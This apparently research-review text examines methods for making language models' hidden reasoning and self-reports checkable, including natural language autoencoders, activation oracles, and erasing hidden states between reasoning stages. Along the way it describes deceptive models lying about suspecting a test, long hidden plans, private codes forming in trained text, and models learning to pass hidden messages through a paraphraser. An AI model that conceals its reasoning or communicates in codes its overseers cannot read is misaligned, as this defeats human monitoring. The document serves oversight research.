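Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, wanted to know whether a model suspected during a task that it was being tested. They give two reasons not to rely on a question such as "Is the preceding transcript from an evaluation?" A deceptive model might lie. The model also has the whole transcript in its input when it answers, so it may connect clues that it hadn't connected during the task, and its answer could be correct without describing anything it thought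 at the time.

The model may use its report in a later reply, but it never has to, because the original question is still in its input.

### Rewarding agreement with measured hidden states

Researchers who know what a hidden state contains can train a model to describe it correctly. The closest published work seems to be on activation oracles, models that receive a hidden state from another model and answer questions about it. The training examples come from conversations where the researchers already know the right answer. In one conversation, a user tells an assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The researchers take a hidden state from the conversation, ask the oracle how the assistant engages the user, and train it towards an answer that mentions such paradoxes.

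Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles in this way and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10%. The oracles also confidently made things up. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one attributed the assistant's answer to how memorable a brand name was. An oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question alone, without reading the hidden state it is asked about.

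*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) takes the opposite approach by training the model whose hidden states are being described, so that others can check claims about those states. Some of its tests use stories and marketplace scenes generated from a template, so the researchers can compute exactly what each hidden state should contain. But the paper tests only whether a claim is true of the hidden state, not whether the explanation describes what the model goes on to compute.

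Ordinary self-reports carry no penalty for being false, and such training adds one. But the penalty comes from the developer, and the model's answers still don't depend on the report. The developer can apply the penalty only to reports about states it can measure, and nobody needs the report for those. For other states, the report's accuracy depends on whether the habit of accurate reporting carries over from the cases that researchers could grade.

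### Rebuilding the hidden state from its description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) grades descriptions without knowing the right answer. It consists of two networks, both adapted from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, takes a hidden state h in the place where a word's vector would normally go and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to produce h again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together to reduce the average squared error

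L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average hidden state. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

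If both networks start as plain copies of the model, training is unstable and the verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize snippets of text and first trained both networks on the summaries, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models. On Gemma 3 27B, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

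The descriptions can reveal silent work that the model's text leaves out. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had relied on that result, and a separate tracing method supported this. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used NLAs on twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. If the models kept the word out of their text, the descriptions must have done more than restate the text being processed, which is a standard objection to such tools. A verbalizer might still guess the word from the hints.

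A vague or empty description now lowers the reward, because the reconstructor depends on it, but a false one can still earn a high reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a hidden state while misdescribing what that state does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found similar mistakes about the input. For a text on Korean historical records, the NLA's description wrongly included a citation of a particular chronicle. Removing true claims from a description increased the reconstruction error more than removing false ones, so the reward favours truth to some extent. But this held only on average, and the rate of false claims hardly changed during training.

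Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how finely the descriptions distinguish true from false. He scored each description by how closely the reconstructor's output matched the real hidden state, which a human reader never sees. He compared each description with eight from other conversations, and the right one won all 320 comparisons. Against a copy of itself that contained one false claim, the original won only 60.2% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and with 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, the result could be luck.

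This is one small test of one released NLA. It also assumes that the NLA's original description was true, and any errors in that description would make the NLA look worse. On the other hand, every false claim was about the conversation, where a reader could check it. Denamganaï did not test claims about the model's own processing, the ones a reader would most want to rely on.

Small falsehoods survive probably because the reward depends on how much a claim helps to rebuild a hidden state, which may have little to do with how much the thing it describes affects the model's behaviour. Suppose, for example, that the topic of a text accounts for 60% of the variance in a hidden state, and the model's suspicion that it is in a test accounts for 0.5%. A description that omits the suspicion loses at most 0.005 of its score, even if the suspicion determines what the model does next.

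In normal use, the rebuilt state never goes back into the model, so the model's answer doesn't depend on the description. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used rebuilt states to change the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the line break suggested that it was planning to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt the hidden state from both versions and added the difference to the model's own state. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time.

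The researchers then replaced the model's hidden state at the line break with the one rebuilt from the mouse description. Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The researchers suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter more at another layer, extend over several tokens, or be poorly preserved when the state is rebuilt. In the first two cases, the replacement would have missed at least part of the plan, because an NLA describes one vector, at one token and one layer, and leaves all the other hidden states in place.

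### Why text that encodes hidden states does not count as readable

A developer could close that bypass by putting an NLA between stages of reasoning. In a system that Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research consider, a verbalizer turns the model's final hidden state into a large block of text at the end of each stage. A reconstructor turns the text back into a hidden state, and the next stage begins from there. The developer repeats this many times and trains the whole chain with rewards for correct answers.

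If the blocks of text passed between stages are long enough for nearly perfect reconstruction, each stage receives almost exactly the hidden state that the previous one produced. The system then works like a model that feeds its hidden states back directly, so its silent computation can run deeper than a few forward passes even though every stage takes in and gives out text. The developer could even remove the text to save time, and the answers would hardly change.

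Text trained to encode hidden states does not count as a readable step in NLS depth, because reconstruction training rewards the words for how well they predict a vector, not for what they mean to people.

A word might lose its meaning in such training. Suppose the verbalizer sometimes describes hidden states about Korean court records by naming a chronicle that the text doesn't mention. If the name happens to bring the reconstructor closer to the right vector, the verbalizer earns a higher reward and uses the name more often. The reconstructor trains on these descriptions, so it learns to connect the name with that kind of state, whether or not the text mentions the chronicle. The name then improves the reconstruction even more in the next round. After enough rounds it might stand for "formal Asian historical prose", and a person reading the description wouldn't know. Denamganaï relates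 this to the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games, where a signal has no meaning beyond the convention that the two players settle on.

Training counters this drift by starting the networks from readable summaries and penalizing the verbalizer for moving away from that way of writing. This has mostly worked so far, and the NLAs that researchers have examined seem to rely on ordinary meaning. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstruction score fell only slightly. In Denamganaï's test, a rewrite that kept the meaning moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to another state's description.

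There are also signs that training pushes the text away from being readable. In some early runs without the readable start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction score went up. Even with the readable start, the writing got steadily worse during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough optimization would probably produce a private code eventually.

The exclusion has to work before training, so it is a precaution against an incentive and doesn't imply that current NLAs write in code. Sheffield and colleagues don't object to using NLAs to inspect a model, but they are concerned with models that do their own reasoning through such text.

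### Erasing the hidden state and continuing from text

A model that has to rebuild a hidden state needs to put everything about the vector into words, including things people have no words for, while a model that only has to finish a task can leave most of that out. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) uses the weaker requirement of finishing a task. Its model reads a question and writes at most 50 to 150 tokens of reasoning, depending on the task. The same model then has to answer from that reasoning alone, without seeing the question.

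The training reward compares the model with a frozen copy from before the training:

R = ln P(answer | text) − ln P′(answer | text′)

Here P is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer after reading its own text, and P′ is the probability the frozen copy assigns to that answer after reading its own text, text′. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. A penalty keeps the model's reasoning close to what the frozen copy would write, which discourages private codes.

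Viteri and colleagues compared this with a version that keeps the question visible when the model answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracies were as follows:

| Task | Before training | Trained, question stays visible | Trained, question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| SVAMP, simpler word problems | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
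| ARC-Challenge, school science | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |

Removing the question lowered scores by 3.6 percentage points on average, with most of the drop on MMLU. Before the training, the model added numbers by listing them and stating a wrong total, but afterwards it wrote out a running sum that a reader could check line by line.

To test how much the models relied on their text, the researchers corrupted it in five ways, such as deleting words or changing characters. The models that couldn't see the question lost 8.9 percentage points more accuracy on average than those that could. The difference was 25 points on ARC but almost zero on addition, because both kinds of model needed every digit to add correctly.

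The ARC result may be less impressive than it looks. Text containing only the answer would also be fragile, since a model that can't see the question can't recover a deleted answer. Garcia's experiments showed how readily small models copy a stated answer. Viteri and colleagues claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer, and concede that a model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification that happens to be correct. They consider this unlikely on hard problems, where the model can't get the answer that quickly. But a stronger model might well do it on ARC, since Qwen-2.5-32B could answer most of those questions with almost no room to write.

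There is better evidence that the words keep their ordinary meaning. The texts Llama wrote for GSM8K problems also helped other models predict the answers, including GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019 that presumably could not decipher a sophisticated code.

Agents on long tasks already work in a similar way when the software replaces their full history with a summary the model wrote. The model then has to rely on this report of its earlier work for anything it can't look up again. Sheffield and colleagues note that carrying over a text summary adds nothing to a model's depth. But such summaries mostly describe reasoning and actions already in the text. They would be closer to a true self-report if the work they described had been silent.

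### A worked example with random erasure

The following design and its numbers are illustrative. A model works in silent stages and writes a short report after each one. The software then erases the model's hidden states with probability p, and the model can't tell in advance whether this will happen. After an erasure, it has to continue from its reports alone.

Suppose the model leaves out an intermediate result, and after an erasure this lowers its chance of completing the task by d. If an erasure happens with probability p, the omission lowers the overall chance of completion by p·d. With p = 0.1 and d = 0.6, that is 0.06. If training also penalizes length, and the penalty for including the result is equivalent to a 0.02 drop in the chance of completion, the model does better to include it. At p = 0.1, it would still gain from leaving out any result with d below 0.2. At p = 0.5, that threshold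 falls to 0.04.

If the next stage depends on accurate information, a false statement hurts performance as much as an omission. This training therefore gives a model an incentive to report accurately in every run, including the nine in ten where nothing is erased afterward.

But d = 0 for many of the things people want to know. Suppose a patient's sex has tilted the model's reading of a hormone level towards one diagnosis. The next stage needs the diagnosis to choose a treatment, but it can continue without a record of what tilted the diagnosis. The expected penalty for leaving out the influence is p × 0, so it is zero for any p. The same gap appeared in ordinary written reasoning when models left the patient's sex out of text that they needed.

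At p = 1, the software erases the hidden states after every stage, and the report becomes written reasoning again. But the model makes k silent passes between entries, instead of the one in ordinary written reasoning, so its opaque serial depth is about k times as great. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, whose single pass has a depth of at most 11,662, ten silent passes would raise the limit to about 117,000.

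When p is below 1, the greatest depth is higher still, because some runs go through many stages without an erasure. At p = 0.1, a model would complete 20 stages in a row without an erasure about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Sheffield and colleagues expect the greatest depth a system reaches in practice to matter most, so by their measure a small chance of erasure would earn a developer little credit.

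### Whether anything is left of the efficiency

Together, the first two conditions require the silent reasoning to pass through text, which is also what makes ordinary written reasoning load-bearing. So a self-report can be as constrained as written reasoning only by becoming a form of it. A developer who chose silent reasoning to save time or carry more information may then seem to have gained nothing.

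That conclusion is too strong, because the developer can choose how often the model has to write. Suppose a problem takes 600 tokens of ordinary reasoning, and therefore 600 forward passes. A model that does the same work in four stages, each with 50 silent passes and a 40-token report, needs 360. This saves 40% of the passes and gives a reader 160 tokens instead of 600. If each report took 100 tokens, the model would need 600 passes again.

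The reports must therefore be short and leave out most of the hidden state. An NLA uses about 500 tokens to describe a single hidden state and still misses 20% to 40% of the variance. Describing silent work in that much detail at every stage would take too many tokens for any model. A short report includes what the next stage needs and omits whatever has a low d. The steps within each stage are omitted for the same reason, so a reader doesn't see them.

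The dilemma is therefore a matter of degree. A developer can regain some efficiency by spacing the reports further apart, but this allows longer chains of unreadable reasoning between them.

### The best case for designs in between

With random erasure, the model has to write a report every time but loses its hidden states only occasionally. If it can't predict the erasures, its reports should be just as good in the runs without one. A developer could also measure how much the reports leave out by comparing how often the model succeeds with and without an erasure. If it succeeds 80% of the time without an erasure and 75% of the time with one, its reports are missing something that matters to the task.

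Erasure would also disrupt long plans that a model kept out of its reports. At p = 0.1, a hidden plan would survive 20 stages only 12% of the time. This is perhaps the strongest argument for such a design, since many people worry most about long hidden plans. However, erasing the hidden states doesn't change the model's weights, so a model with a lasting tendency to pursue some goal could form the same plan again after each erasure, especially if the plan was short.

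Other proposals try to keep the words in their ordinary meaning. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, collects several and warns that few have been tested empirically. One, which he credits to Biddulph, is similar to random erasure, though nobody had built it when Schulz wrote. A model in training starts the reasoning, and at a random point a frozen copy takes over and finishes the task. Training then adjusts only the last step before the handover. The frozen copy can't learn a new code, so the model in training does best to write in a way the copy already understands.

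Schulz also proposes running a frozen copy alongside the model and, as the model writes, replacing its stored hidden states with the copy's. The model's own silent work could then reach later steps only through its choice of words, which would narrow the bypass without erasing the question. In a third method, which he calls paraphrasing, another model rewords the text before the reasoning continues. This offers less protection during training, since Mathew and colleagues found that two models under enough pressure could learn to pass hidden messages through a paraphraser.

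All of these methods have drawbacks. A frozen reader limits the model that writes for it, because the model can't use any idea the reader can't follow. A developer under commercial pressure might also erase hidden states during training but keep them in deployment, where they save time. The reports would then stay accurate only because the model had learned to write them that way, and later training could change that.

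None of these designs protects content that the model doesn't need to continue. A developer could try to create that need by giving the reader of the report another task. After the diagnosis, for instance, a text-only reader might have to predict what the model would have said if the patient had been of the other sex. The developer could find the true answer by rerunning the model with that one word changed, and reward reports that led to correct predictions. Leaving out the influence of the patient's sex would then lower the reward, and d would no longer be zero. But this rewards agreement with a measurement, and it covers only the influences that someone thought to test.
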